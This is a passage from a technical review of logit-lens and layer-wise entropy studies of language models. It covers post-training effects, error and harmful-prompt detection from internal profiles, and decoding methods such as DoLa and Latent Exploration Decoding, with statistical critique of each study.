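The observations of Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues are compatible with those of Tan, Wang and colleagues, because the middle layers can look the same before and after post-training while the output becomes sharper. The output can also be sharper if entropy falls at a later layer after post-training. For example, a post-trained model could have more entropy than its base model at layer 15 but less at layer 28.

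The main conflict is over the middle layers. Meng and colleagues report a difference of several nats there, while Tan, Wang and colleagues report hardly any, although both groups use Qwen2.5-Math-7B as a base model. Both could be right, because one group used a normalised readout and a model trained with reinforcement learning, while the other used a raw readout, a model trained on R1's answers, and different text. Running the base model and both post-trained models on the same set of solutions, with both readouts, would show which of these differences matters.

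### Six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models

The best-controlled comparison so far is by Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, with six pairs of models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral, OLMo and DeepSeek families. Zhou did not measure entropy, but how far each layer's distribution is from the same model's final distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\ell \,\|\, p_L).$$

In all six families, the instruction-tuned model stayed farther from its own final prediction until later in the network.

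A sharper output could produce this result even if the intermediate layers were unchanged. Suppose an intermediate layer gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each in both the base model and the instruction-tuned model. If the base model's output probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the distance from the intermediate layer to the output is 0.51 nats. If the instruction-tuned model's are 0.99 and 0.01, the distance is 1.61 nats.

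Zhou therefore also compared positions where the two versions' outputs had similar entropy, a similar top probability and a similar lead of the top token over the second. In the late layers, the instruction-tuned models were still farther from their final predictions, by 0.43 nats with an untrained lens and 0.76 nats with a tuned lens.

This matching does not control for very unlikely tokens, which can have a large effect on the KL divergence. Suppose a layer gives some token a probability of 0.1. That token adds 0.69 nats to the divergence if the output gives it a probability of one in 10,000, and 1.61 nats if the output gives it one in 100 million. The entropy of the output differs by only about 0.001 nats between the two cases, so the two outputs would count as matched.

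Two other checks avoid this problem because they don't use the final distribution. Given identical text, the instruction-tuned models' distributions changed more from one layer to the next. Their top token also changed an average of 0.2 more times in the remaining layers. So the effect probably doesn't come only from the tails of the output distributions.

The choice of text makes a large difference. For four of the families, Zhou had one version write the text and then ran both versions over it. The instruction-tuned model read the text once in its chat format and once without it. The figures show how much farther it was from its final prediction than the base model:

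| Writer of the text | Chat format | All positions (nats) | Matched outputs (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | Yes | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| Instruction-tuned model | No | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Base model | Yes | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Base model | No | 0.43 | 0.01 |

On the base model's text, the difference almost disappears once the outputs match. The estimate with the chat format is imprecise, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.23 nats. Without the chat format, the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.06 nats, which excludes the 0.20 nats measured on the instruction-tuned model's text. Zhou gives these results less weight because the matching worked less well on this text. Even so, they suggest that instruction-tuned models settle later mainly on the kind of text they have learned to write.

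*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reports similar evidence from a comparison of Gemma 2 9B's activations before and after instruction tuning. The two versions had similar activations at corresponding depths on web pages, but their later layers differed on prompts from IFEval, a test of instruction following.

Zhou's results also suggest that predictions settle later after post-training, which partly supports Meng and colleagues. But they do not confirm that the intermediate layers have higher entropy, because a layer can have very low entropy and still be very far from the final prediction. This happens, for example, when the layer puts 0.99 on "a" and the output puts 0.99 on "Rome". The results also do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since released instruction-tuned models usually go through several stages of post-training.

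### Swapping the feed-forward modules

To find out which layers cause the later settling, Zhou exchanged feed-forward modules between the base and instruction-tuned versions in five of the pairs. Each exchange covered about 40% of the layers, early, in the middle or late in the network, while the text stayed the same. The distance from the final prediction, measured over the last fifth of the layers, changed as follows:

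| Exchange | Early (nats) | Middle (nats) | Late (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned modules in the base model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
| Base modules in the instruction-tuned model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

Swapping the late modules had the largest average effect in both directions, and the effect had the same sign in all five families but varied widely in size. Putting base modules into the instruction-tuned model reduced the distance by 1.02 nats in Qwen 3 4B but by only 0.14 nats in OLMo 2 7B. Random changes of a matched size in the late layers had almost no effect (+0.003 nats), so disturbing these layers is not enough to delay the prediction.

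The design favours the late modules, though. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, the late exchange covers layers 19 to 31, counting from zero, so it directly changes the layers where Zhou takes the measurement. The early and middle exchanges stop before those layers. The result was also less clear in a second run, where late instruction-tuned modules raised the base model's distance by only 0.07 nats, with an interval that includes zero. Base modules from a window just before the late one reduced the instruction-tuned model's distance by 0.38 nats. The late feed-forward modules clearly contribute, but the evidence does not show that the change is limited to them.

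The exchange also affected the answers of Gemma 3 4B, which Zhou chose for a case study because its late modules had large effects. In blind comparisons on prompts that test an assistant's manner, the intact instruction-tuned model beat the version with late base modules 94.7% of the time. Inserting early base modules barely changed the scores for manner. With late base modules, accuracy on 60 multiple-choice questions fell from 52% to 48%, and accuracy on 40 reasoning problems rose from 85% to 93%. These tests are too small to rule out a moderate loss of ability, but the change in manner was much larger.

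### Can a base model and its fine-tuned version share a lens?

Comparing the two models with tuned lenses requires either one lens for both or a separate lens for each. A shared lens may fit one model better than the other, and separate lenses may differ because of how each was trained. Either problem can look like a difference between the models.

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested whether a lens trained on LLaMA 13B also works on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. They kept the matrix and constant trained for each layer of LLaMA but used Vicuna's unembedding. On a set of conversations, they found no significant difference in how closely this transferred lens and a lens trained on Vicuna matched Vicuna's output. On text like LLaMA's training data, the transferred lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of the lens trained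 on Vicuna. The transferred lens did much better than the logit lens.

The group concludes that fine-tuning had little effect on the representations the lens uses. This is evidence that the two models store information in nearly the same format, so one lens can compare them reasonably well. Their entropy profiles could still differ, because the model can store a different prediction at layer 20 after fine-tuning while using the same format.

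The worst-case error of 0.3 bits per byte is also large. English text has roughly four bytes per token, so this is about 1.2 bits, or 0.8 nats, per token, which is as large as the 0.76-nat difference that Zhou measured with tuned lenses. The transferred lens may be much more accurate at most layers, but a study that relies on one should report its error at each layer. Vicuna is an early chat model, so its results may not carry over to models trained with long reinforcement learning.

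### Where does reinforcement learning change the network?

Entropy profiles show changes in decoded predictions, but researchers can also compare activations and weights directly. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, found that reinforcement learning makes activations inside the network stronger and more diverse. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, models trained with DPO don't follow this trend.

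Many different internal signals can raise the probability of the same token, so more diverse activations do not necessarily mean more candidates for the next token. Stronger activations could also lower the entropy of a raw readout just by making the hidden vectors longer.

Post-training changes weights throughout the network. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared weights before and after training for ten models and seven algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO. Only 5% to 30% of the parameters changed, and the share was similarly small in nearly every weight matrix. Runs with different random seeds, data or algorithms changed more of the same parameters than chance would predict.

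The updates to almost all matrices were also nearly full-rank, so they could affect almost every direction of the vectors those matrices act on. This seems to contradict a 2026 result, cited by Chen and colleagues, that the weight changes from RLVR are close to rank one. Both can be true if an update changes one direction a lot and all the others slightly.

So reinforcement learning changes weights in more than just the last few layers. We can't infer from this how much each layer's predictions change, because the effect of a weight depends on the activations it multiplies. Also, when an early layer adds a slightly different vector, it alters the running total for every later layer, so the largest differences in activations could appear near the end even if training had changed all layers equally.

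A comparison also needs to separate the effect of training from the differences between training runs. Chen and colleagues trained the same base model several times with different random seeds. For each version, they listed the 10,000 strongest connections between features in two layers. They measured the distance between two versions as the fraction of all connections on either list that were not on both. A distance of 0.06 means that about 300 of the 10,000 connections on each list are missing from the other.

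| Training | Distance from the base model | Distance between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.057–0.061 | 0.034–0.038 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.044–0.045 | 0.022–0.026 |
| DPO, 29 steps, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |
| GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 |

After supervised fine-tuning, both models were clearly farther from their base versions than repeated runs were from one another. On Qwen3-1.7B, though, the distance between two runs of the same recipe was more than half the distance between the base model and a fine-tuned one. The models trained with GRPO were no farther from the base model than from each other, although training had improved their accuracy. Chen and colleagues also cite two other 2026 studies that found supervised fine-tuning changed models internally more than reinforcement learning did.

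The GRPO result does not show that reinforcement learning leaves the network unchanged. The runs lasted only 100 to 300 steps on a small model, and the group measured the connections at the last token of 500 general text prompts. If post-training mainly affects the network on text like the training data, as the results for Gemma 2 9B and Zhou's pairs suggest, the effect should be hardest to see on general text.

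Even four repeated runs provide limited statistical evidence. If training changed the model no more than a rerun does, the base model would be like a fifth run, as likely as any other to be the outlier. It would then stand apart from the other four by chance up to one time in five. Chen and colleagues therefore rely more on the size of the effect and its replication on a second model.

None of the three groups that found conflicting entropy profiles reports repeating the post-training to see how much the profiles vary between runs. Chance is a less likely explanation for Zhou's result, because all six model families differ in the same direction, which would happen only once in 32 times if each direction were equally likely. For reinforcement learning alone, the missing experiment is to train one base model several times with GRPO and run every resulting model on the same mathematical solutions.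 A later fall in entropy would be convincing if it were larger than the spread between those runs.

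## Do layer-wise profiles reveal errors that the final output does not?

A model's answers tend to be correct more often when its final probabilities have low entropy. A layer-wise profile therefore helps to find errors only if it improves on predictions made from the final probabilities, which require no access to hidden vectors.

Layer-wise profiles could in principle reveal errors that the final output does not. Suppose a model answers "Rome" to one question and "Lyon" to another, each with a probability of 0.9 and the same final entropy. "Rome" has been the top token since layer 20, but "Lyon" overtook "Paris" only two layers from the end. The second profile would probably show a brief rise in entropy in the late layers, and such rises might be more common in wrong answers.

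Most studies of this question report an AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores better than a randomly chosen wrong one.

### Large group differences, weak individual predictions

Meng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH500 from the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They grouped the 8,000 answers by collapse depth, which measures how deep in the network entropy first falls to 0.25 nats. Accuracy rose from 17% in the group with the shallowest collapse to 41% in the group with the deepest. But collapse depth predicted whether a single answer was correct with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

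Both results can be true because right and wrong answers overlap so much. Suppose there are five groups of 1,600 answers, with accuracies of 17%, 23%, 29%, 35% and 41%. The deepest group contains 656 right answers and 944 wrong ones, and the other groups contain 1,664 of the 2,320 right answers. These counts give an AUROC of 0.62.

The effect is still highly significant, because the sample is large. The rank correlation between collapse depth and correctness was about 0.15. Among $n$ independent answers with no real relationship, chance typically produces correlations of around $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1 for 100 answers but 0.011 for 8,000. A correlation of 0.15 would mean little in the first case and is overwhelming evidence in the second, but it's equally weak as a predictor in both. (The 8,000 answers are not independent, since 16 of them share each problem. Even if they were worth only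 500 independent answers, 0.15 would be more than three times the typical chance value.)

Pooling all the answers also mixes two questions. If entropy simply falls later on problems that the model finds easy, collapse depth will predict correctness across problems without helping anyone choose between two answers to the same problem. Meng and colleagues tested that choice directly by selecting one of 16 answers in several ways:

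| Answer selected | MATH500 | DeepMind500 (harder mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest collapse depth | 63.2% | 41.4% | 32.8% |
| Highest likelihood | 68.4% | 46.5% | 34.3% |
| Lowest final-layer entropy | 68.7% | 47.9% | 36.9% |
| Best combination of likelihood and depth | 71.6% | 54.8% | 36.2% |

Collapse depth alone did worse than either output measure on all three tests. Adding it to likelihood helped, so it seems to contain some information that likelihood lacks. But the table doesn't include likelihood combined with final-layer entropy, so it doesn't show whether the extra information has to come from the earlier layers.

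### Detecting wrong facts

Yang and colleagues report much higher scores with TriLens, which uses the entropies of the running total, the attention output and the feed-forward output at each layer, giving 84 to 126 numbers per answer. They trained a small neural network on these numbers to separate supported answers from hallucinated ones, using instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The AUROC on held-out examples from four question-answering datasets was between 0.81 and 0.94. Two measures of the output scored far lower, with perplexity at 0.53 to 0.75 and average output entropy at 0.59 to 0.74. The strongest earlier method they tested, a trained detector based on how each layer updates the running total, scored 0.74 to 0.84.

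The output measures can do better than this, though. In an appendix, the group scored answers by the entropy of one layer at a time. For Llama 3 on the HotpotQA dataset, the last layer reached 0.86, while the average output entropy in the main comparison reached 0.67. Both describe the model's final distribution, so the gap must come from how the group computed them, perhaps from which tokens it used.

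The last layer was the best single layer in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. For these four, the results show how much the rest of the profile adds:

| Model and dataset | Last layer only | Running total, all layers | All three entropies, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
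| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The profile improves on the final entropy in every row, by 0.06 to 0.16. The module entropies contribute too, since giving the classifier three copies of the running total's entropies did not produce the same gain. But the comparison is tilted towards the profile, because the last-layer score is a single number with no training. A stronger baseline would be a classifier trained on many features of the output, such as the entropy, the top probability and the lead over the second token at every position in the answer.

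The best single layer was sometimes surprisingly early. In Gemma 2, it was the second of 42 layers on one dataset (AUROC 0.70) and the third on another (0.75). Layers this close to the input can do little to compare an answer with the facts, so their scores may reflect differences in wording between the true and false answers.

Yang and colleagues' detector kept much of its accuracy on new data, with an average AUROC of 0.85 when trained on one dataset and tested on another, compared with 0.91 on the same dataset. However, all four datasets consist of English question answering, and each model had its own detector. The models read prepared answers, so these scores do not measure how well the method would catch a model's own mistakes.

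*LLM Microscope* tests six instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, on their own answers. A classifier predicted whether each answer was correct, using the entropy of the logit-lens distribution at each layer and the rank and probability of the token the model chose. Its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.71 to 0.94 on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Asking the models to rate their own confidence from 0 to 100 usually worked much less well, although for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA it was nearly as good (0.78 against 0.79).

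In all six models, a classifier that used every layer except the last had a higher AUROC than one that used only the last. But in a classifier that used all the layers, the most important features were the last layer's entropy and the probability it gave to the chosen token. Both can be true because dozens of layers provide many more measurements than one, and the second-to-last layer may be very similar to the output. Removing the last five or ten layers would be a stricter test of whether earlier layers reveal errors that the output does not.

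Classifiers trained on a single early layer also did about as well as those trained on a later one. This could mean that early layers already encode whether the model has the information it needs to answer. It could also mean that early layers encode the topic. If a model answers geography questions more accurately than sports questions, a classifier can predict more errors on sports questions just by recognising the topic.

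In *LLM Microscope*, the tuned lens had a slightly lower AUROC than the logit lens in all six comparisons. A classifier can use any numbers that vary with correctness, even if they don't come from an accurate decoding of the model's prediction. TriLens would score the same if the token labels were shuffled, so successful detection isn't evidence that the model was undecided between the decoded tokens.

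### Does the model use the document it was given?

*LLM Microscope* also tests whether internal measurements can tell a helpful document from a misleading one. Its score rises when the output resembles the passages that the model attends to most, and falls when the feed-forward modules change the logit-lens distribution a lot, which the paper treats as a sign of reliance on learned facts. The output baseline is the increase in the log-likelihood of the right answer. The table gives the share of trivia questions on which each measure favoured the correct document, averaged over four models:

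| Measure | Against a document with a false answer | Against an unrelated document |
|---|---|---|
| Internal score | 79% | 84% |
| Log-likelihood of the right answer | 85% | 77% |
| Stated confidence | 20–21% | 66–79% |

Neither the log-likelihood measure nor the internal score is better overall, but the internal score needs only the model's own output. The log-likelihood measure requires the right answer, which someone checking a document usually doesn't have. The figures for stated confidence may understate how well it works, because a tie counts as a failure and a model may well give the same round number twice.

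### Late settling as a measure of reasoning effort

In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose measuring reasoning effort by depth rather than length, because longer reasoning is not always better. They compare each layer's distribution with the final one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is their average KL divergence from their midpoint. It is zero when the distributions are identical and cannot exceed 0.69 nats. A token settles at the first layer where the divergence is at most 0.5, and it counts as a "deep-thinking token" if it settles in roughly the last 15% of the layers (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model). The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in an answer. In one example, words such as "and" settled early, while numbers after an equals sign settled late.

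Unlike collapse depth, this measure does not count a layer as settled just because it is confident in the wrong token. But it too records only the first crossing. As with Zhou's KL measurements, a sharper final distribution can increase the distance even if the intermediate layer's distribution stays the same, so a high ratio may partly reflect confidence in the final output.

The group tested eight reasoning model variants from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families on three mathematics competitions and GPQA, with 25 answers per question. They sorted the answers into five bins by each measure and correlated the measure with the bins' accuracy. The average correlation was 0.69 for the deep-thinking ratio, 0.59 for shorter answers and 0.57 for lower output entropy. The best output measure, which is based on how far the final distribution is from uniform, reached 0.61.

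This advantage is less consistent than the averages suggest. The deep-thinking ratio had a higher correlation than low output entropy in 20 of the 32 combinations of model and test, and a higher correlation than shortness in 20 of the 32. If each comparison were a coin toss, the ratio would come out ahead in at least 20 of 32 about one time in nine.

A high correlation across five groups is also weak evidence that a measure predicts whether a single answer is correct. The five invented groups in the MATH500 example have evenly spaced accuracies, so numbering them 1 to 5 gives a correlation of 1, even though the AUROC is 0.62. With only five points, a correlation has to be above about 0.88 to be statistically significant on its own.

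*Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar measure of settling and concludes that too many tokens settle late for late settling alone to be informative. It therefore examines whether the late-settling tokens include those that matter most for the answer. The large number of late-settling tokens is consistent with *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, which found late settling in most of its models.

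Answer length is the most obvious confound. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divided each model's answers to MATH-500 into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was 93% accurate in its best group, where answers were fairly short, and 44% accurate in the longest group. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from it fell from 91% to 24%. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's longest answers were only a few points less accurate than those in its best group.

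Length could affect the deep-thinking ratio through repetition. In the group's example, once the answer "13" had appeared in the text, it emerged in earlier layers. A response that repeats itself would then be long, wrong and full of tokens that settle early. Comparing how well the ratio and length each predict accuracy doesn't rule this out. That would require testing whether the ratio still predicts accuracy among responses of similar length to the same question.

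*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) makes such a comparison by measuring each answer's length relative to the correct answers to the same question, so that hard questions with long answers don't create the pattern. Accuracy then varied with length mostly on questions that the model solved some of the time. It stayed high on easy questions at nearly all lengths, and low on the hardest ones.

### Harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes

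In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) try to detect harmful requests rather than wrong answers. They compute the logit-lens entropy at each prompt token, at one layer, and track whether it rises or falls over the prompt. Their main score is the share of token-to-token steps in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction is downward in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B but upward in Gemma 7B, so it has to be estimated for each model.

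They compared three sets of harmful requests with two sets of ordinary ones. About two thirds of the way through the network, the average AUROC was 0.94 for Llama and Qwen3 and 0.76 for Gemma. They conclude that the signal is strongest in the intermediate layers and consists mainly of the trend in entropy, not its level.

Their appendix weakens this conclusion. Mean entropy at the final probed layer reached 0.91 for Llama and 0.92 for Qwen3, so for these two models the intermediate trend improves on a simple output measure by only 0.02 to 0.03. For Gemma, the highest entropy at any position in the final layer scored 0.84, better than the intermediate trend. (The appendix seems to choose the direction of each feature after the fact, which flatters these figures somewhat.)

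Another result from the appendix suggests that prompt length or wording partly explains the difference between harmful and ordinary prompts. In the first layer of Llama, the highest entropy at any position already separated the two with an AUROC of 0.93. The vectors at that layer mostly reflect the words themselves, and a longer prompt is more likely to contain a position with very high entropy. Length could also affect the trend if entropy falls over the first few tokens and then levels off. The group leaves comparisons with length, topic and perplexity to future work.

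Nikolenko and colleagues ran one demanding control, using harmless prompts from JailbreakBench that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a fictional biography of an identity thief. On this test, the AUROC fell to 0.35 for Llama and Qwen3 and 0.44 for Gemma. A value below 0.5 means that the harmless prompts usually scored as more harmful than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues accept that the score responds to how a prompt is composed, not to whether it is harmful. They did not check whether any of the harmful prompts would have succeeded.

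### What else could a detector be reading?

The look-alike prompts show the general problem. Ali and colleagues could identify the task, the text format and the model family from entropy profiles alone, often almost perfectly. If wrong answers in a dataset tend to be longer, or harmful prompts tend to be single commands, a detector can score well by recognising that difference. The studies control for this to varying degrees:

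| Study | Models | Most relevant control | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Base | Selects among answers to the same problem | No comparison at equal length |
| Yang and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | Tests on datasets not used in training | Wording of prepared answers |
| *LLM Microscope* | Instruction-tuned | Same prompt format within each dataset | Topic and difficulty |
| Chen, Peng and colleagues | Reasoning models | Length as a rival predictor | Length and difficulty may still explain part of the effect |
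| Nikolenko and colleagues | Base Llama and Gemma, post-trained Qwen3 | Harmless look-alikes | Length and topic |

The prompt format can also change what a profile measures. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) examines models that detect fake news by answering A or B. In the middle layers, the top token is often an ordinary word rather than A or B, so its probability does not measure the model's confidence in a verdict. The study therefore relies on the upper layers, where the letters appear.

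*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses a design that would suit studies of layer-wise profiles. It trains classifiers on hidden vectors to predict whether a model will solve arithmetic problems written in digits, with an AUROC of up to 0.93, and applies them to problems written in words. It also combines these classifiers with the output's entropy and log-probability in one regression, which shows how much the hidden vectors add to the information in the output.

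None of the five studies in the table tests a detector on both a base model and its post-trained version. Nikolenko and colleagues include base and post-trained models, but from different families, so any effect of post-training can't be separated from differences in architecture and pretraining data. Testing the same model before and after post-training matters because post-training often makes the final probabilities less well calibrated. Intermediate layers might then add more to error detection after post-training than before, even if their profiles hardly change.

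## What happens when decoding or training uses intermediate distributions?

Some groups have used intermediate distributions to choose tokens, select answers or train models. Their experiments also test whether these distributions contain useful information that the final one lacks, but a higher score alone doesn't show that they do. Suppose a method mixes the probabilities from layer 30 into the output, and accuracy rises by a point. Layer 30 may have given more probability to good alternatives, or the mixing may just have flattened the output, which a higher temperature could do without using any earlier layer. Distinguishing these explanations requires a control that changes the output just as much without using the intermediate distribution.

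### DoLa: subtracting an earlier layer

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, introduced a decoding method that favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. At each step, it picks the earlier layer $m$ whose distribution differs most from the final one, by Jensen–Shannon divergence. It discards every token with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability and gives the others new probabilities:

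$$p(i) \propto \frac{p_L(i)}{p_m(i)}.$$

In the group's example, the wrong answer, "Seattle", is about equally likely in all layers, while the right answer, "Olympia", becomes more likely in the later ones. If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.5 in both the earlier and final layers, and "Olympia" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the ratios of final to earlier probability are 1 and 4. Normalizing these ratios gives "Olympia" a probability of 0.8.

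DoLa raised the scores of the first LLaMA models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 12 to 17 points. On school mathematics, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points for the smallest model to a gain of 2.8 for the largest. Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues tried DoLa on five newer reasoning models. Average accuracy changed by less than 0.4 points on four of them and fell by 5 points on QwQ-32B.

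### Latent Exploration Decoding: adding the last few layers

DoLa lowers the probability of tokens that an earlier layer favours. Latent Exploration Decoding (LED), the method that Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues propose, raises it. Both could work, because they use different layers: in the group's comparison, DoLa drew on the lower 20 layers and LED on the last eight. The motivation for LED is the group's finding that these layers have higher entropy than the output. At each step, LED does the following:

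1. It decodes the last eight layers and keeps only the eight tokens that the last layer ranks highest. It does not rescale their probabilities at this point, so a layer that gives these tokens little probability has little influence.
2. It adds the probabilities cumulatively, starting from the end: the last layer alone, the last two layers, the last three, and so on. Rescaling each sum gives eight mixtures.
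3. It selects the mixture with the highest entropy.
4. It makes a random draw to decide whether to use that mixture. If the top token has a final probability of 0.8, LED samples from the final distribution 80% of the time and from the mixture 20% of the time.

LED does this only while the model is reasoning, and decodes the written answer normally. Here is one step with three layers and three tokens, using invented probabilities:

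| | "so" | "wait" | "but" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Second-to-last layer | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| Third-to-last layer | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | |
| Mixture of the last two | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Mixture of all three | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.86 |

The two earlier layers put the rest of their probability on other tokens, which LED ignores. LED selects the mixture of the last two layers and uses it a fifth of the time, which gives overall probabilities of 0.77 for "so", 0.18 for "wait" and 0.06 for "but". Raising the temperature by 10% would have given 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06.

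In this example, LED has almost the same effect as raising the temperature slightly, and by more where the model is less certain. That alone might help, since Wang, Yu and colleagues improved accuracy by raising the temperature only at uncertain positions, without using any earlier layer. A good control for LED would keep the random draw but replace the mixture with the final distribution, flattened to the same entropy. The LED ablations do not include this control.

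Unlike a change in temperature, a mixture can change the ranking of the tokens. The group describes an example from the 2025 AIME, using Qwen3-4B-Thinking at a temperature of zero. At one point, the last layer favoured "actually", but the selected mixture slightly favoured "wait". After "wait", the model re-examined the problem and solved it. With ordinary decoding, it kept listing cases until it reached the length limit. This shows that an intermediate distribution can point to a useful alternative, but it is only one problem out of 30.

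Rare changes like this can matter a lot. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had the base version of Qwen3-4B answer 120 AIME problems and compared its top token at every position with that of a GRPO-trained version. Wherever the two differed, they inserted the trained model's token. This affected about 4% of positions and raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Inserting the base model's top token at such positions, after the same opening word, gave only 14.7%. The choice of token at these few positions therefore matters, and LED could have a real effect if the late layers tend to favour the right tokens.

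### How large are LED's gains?

Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues tested LED on six sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming. The table gives average scores in percent:

| Model | Pass@1, regular | Pass@1, DoLa | Pass@1, LED | Pass@16, regular | Pass@16, DoLa | Pass@16, LED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78.20 | 77.82 | 79.32 | 89.19 | 89.34 | 89.86 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 70.21 | 70.50 | 70.84 | 86.23 | 86.53 | 86.72 |
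| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 83.65 | 84.04 | 83.92 | 90.87 | 91.32 | 92.48 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.10 | 51.29 | 51.65 | 77.35 | 79.25 | 79.99 |
| QwQ-32B | 77.65 | 72.62 | 78.14 | 90.14 | 88.57 | 89.87 |

Averaged over the five models, LED improved pass@1 by 0.61 points and pass@16 by 1.03.

The pass@1 gain is small but probably real. All five models improved, which would happen by chance 1 time in 32. Pass@1 averages 16 answers per question, so random sampling gives the average gain across the five models a standard error of at most about 0.4 points.

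The pass@16 gain is much less certain, because two of the six tests have only 30 problems each. Solving one more of those problems adds 0.56 points to a model's average, so a gain of 1.03 points amounts to about two problems. The largest gain, 2.64 points for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, came entirely from the AIME tests, where the model solved six more problems from 2025 and one fewer from 2024. All the experiments used a single random seed.

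That largest gain also fits poorly with the group's explanation that LED restores the exploration that reinforcement learning removed, because R1-Distill-Llama-8B learned from another model's answers through supervised fine-tuning. QwQ-32B fits better, since its final distribution seems less collapsed than those of newer models and its pass@16 fell slightly with LED. The temperature results also support the explanation. Raising the temperature helped the three newest models with LED but not with regular decoding.

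### What LED's ablations show

The group removed or changed parts of LED on Qwen3-4B-Thinking:

| Version | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular decoding | 78.20 | 89.19 | 12,269 |
| LED | 79.32 | 89.86 | 12,277 |
| Also active in the written answer | 78.74 | 89.89 | 12,446 |
| Final normalisation applied to every layer | 77.97 | 90.65 | 12,510 |
| Each layer's eight probabilities rescaled before adding | 77.92 | 88.45 | 13,070 |
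| Always samples from the mixture | 64.63 | 83.24 | 16,350 |

A version that kept all tokens, instead of the last layer's top eight, produced endless loops, and the group stopped the run.

By default, LED uses the raw readout for every layer except the last. Applying the final normalisation to every layer gave the best pass@16 in the table, but pass@1 fell below that of regular decoding. Normalisation increases the probability that earlier layers give to the final candidates, so those layers count for more in the mixture. Rescaling each layer's probabilities before adding them also gives earlier layers more weight, and it too lowered pass@1 below that of regular decoding.

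LED's pass@1 gain therefore depends on giving the earlier layers little weight and ignoring them at most positions. This is easier to explain if LED mildly flattens the final distribution at some positions than if the earlier layers contain better predictions. The higher pass@16 with normalisation gives the group's view more support, since useful variety among samples raises pass@16. But the difference from default LED is only 0.79 points, and flattening the final distribution might produce the same trade-off between pass@1 and pass@16.

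### LED during reinforcement learning

In another experiment, Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with GRPO on about 750 mathematics problems, after filtering out easy ones, and tested it on about 750 others. One model learned from answers sampled in the regular way, the other from answers sampled with LED. Test accuracy, in percent, was:

| Decoding at test time | Untrained | Trained with regular sampling | Trained with LED |
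|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 31.25 | 41.99 | 43.10 |
| LED | 32.60 | 43.66 | 45.44 |

The first row matters most because it shows whether LED changed what the model learned. With regular decoding, the model trained with LED did better by 1.11 points, or about eight problems. The group doesn't report repeated training runs, so this difference could easily be normal variation between runs. LED also made training slightly faster (4.44 hours instead of 4.87) because the sampled answers were shorter.

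Even a reliable gain would be weak evidence about the intermediate layers, because other changes that keep entropy higher during reinforcement learning, such as DAPO's higher upper clipping limit, often raise accuracy too. It would be fairer to compare LED with ordinary sampling during training, at a temperature high enough to match LED's entropy.

### Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling

LED changes one token at a time. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* instead uses the entropy profile to choose between whole stretches of an answer. It builds on power sampling, a method from *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025). Power sampling samples an answer $y$ in proportion to $p(y)^a$, where $p(y)$ is the probability of the whole answer and $a$ is usually 4.

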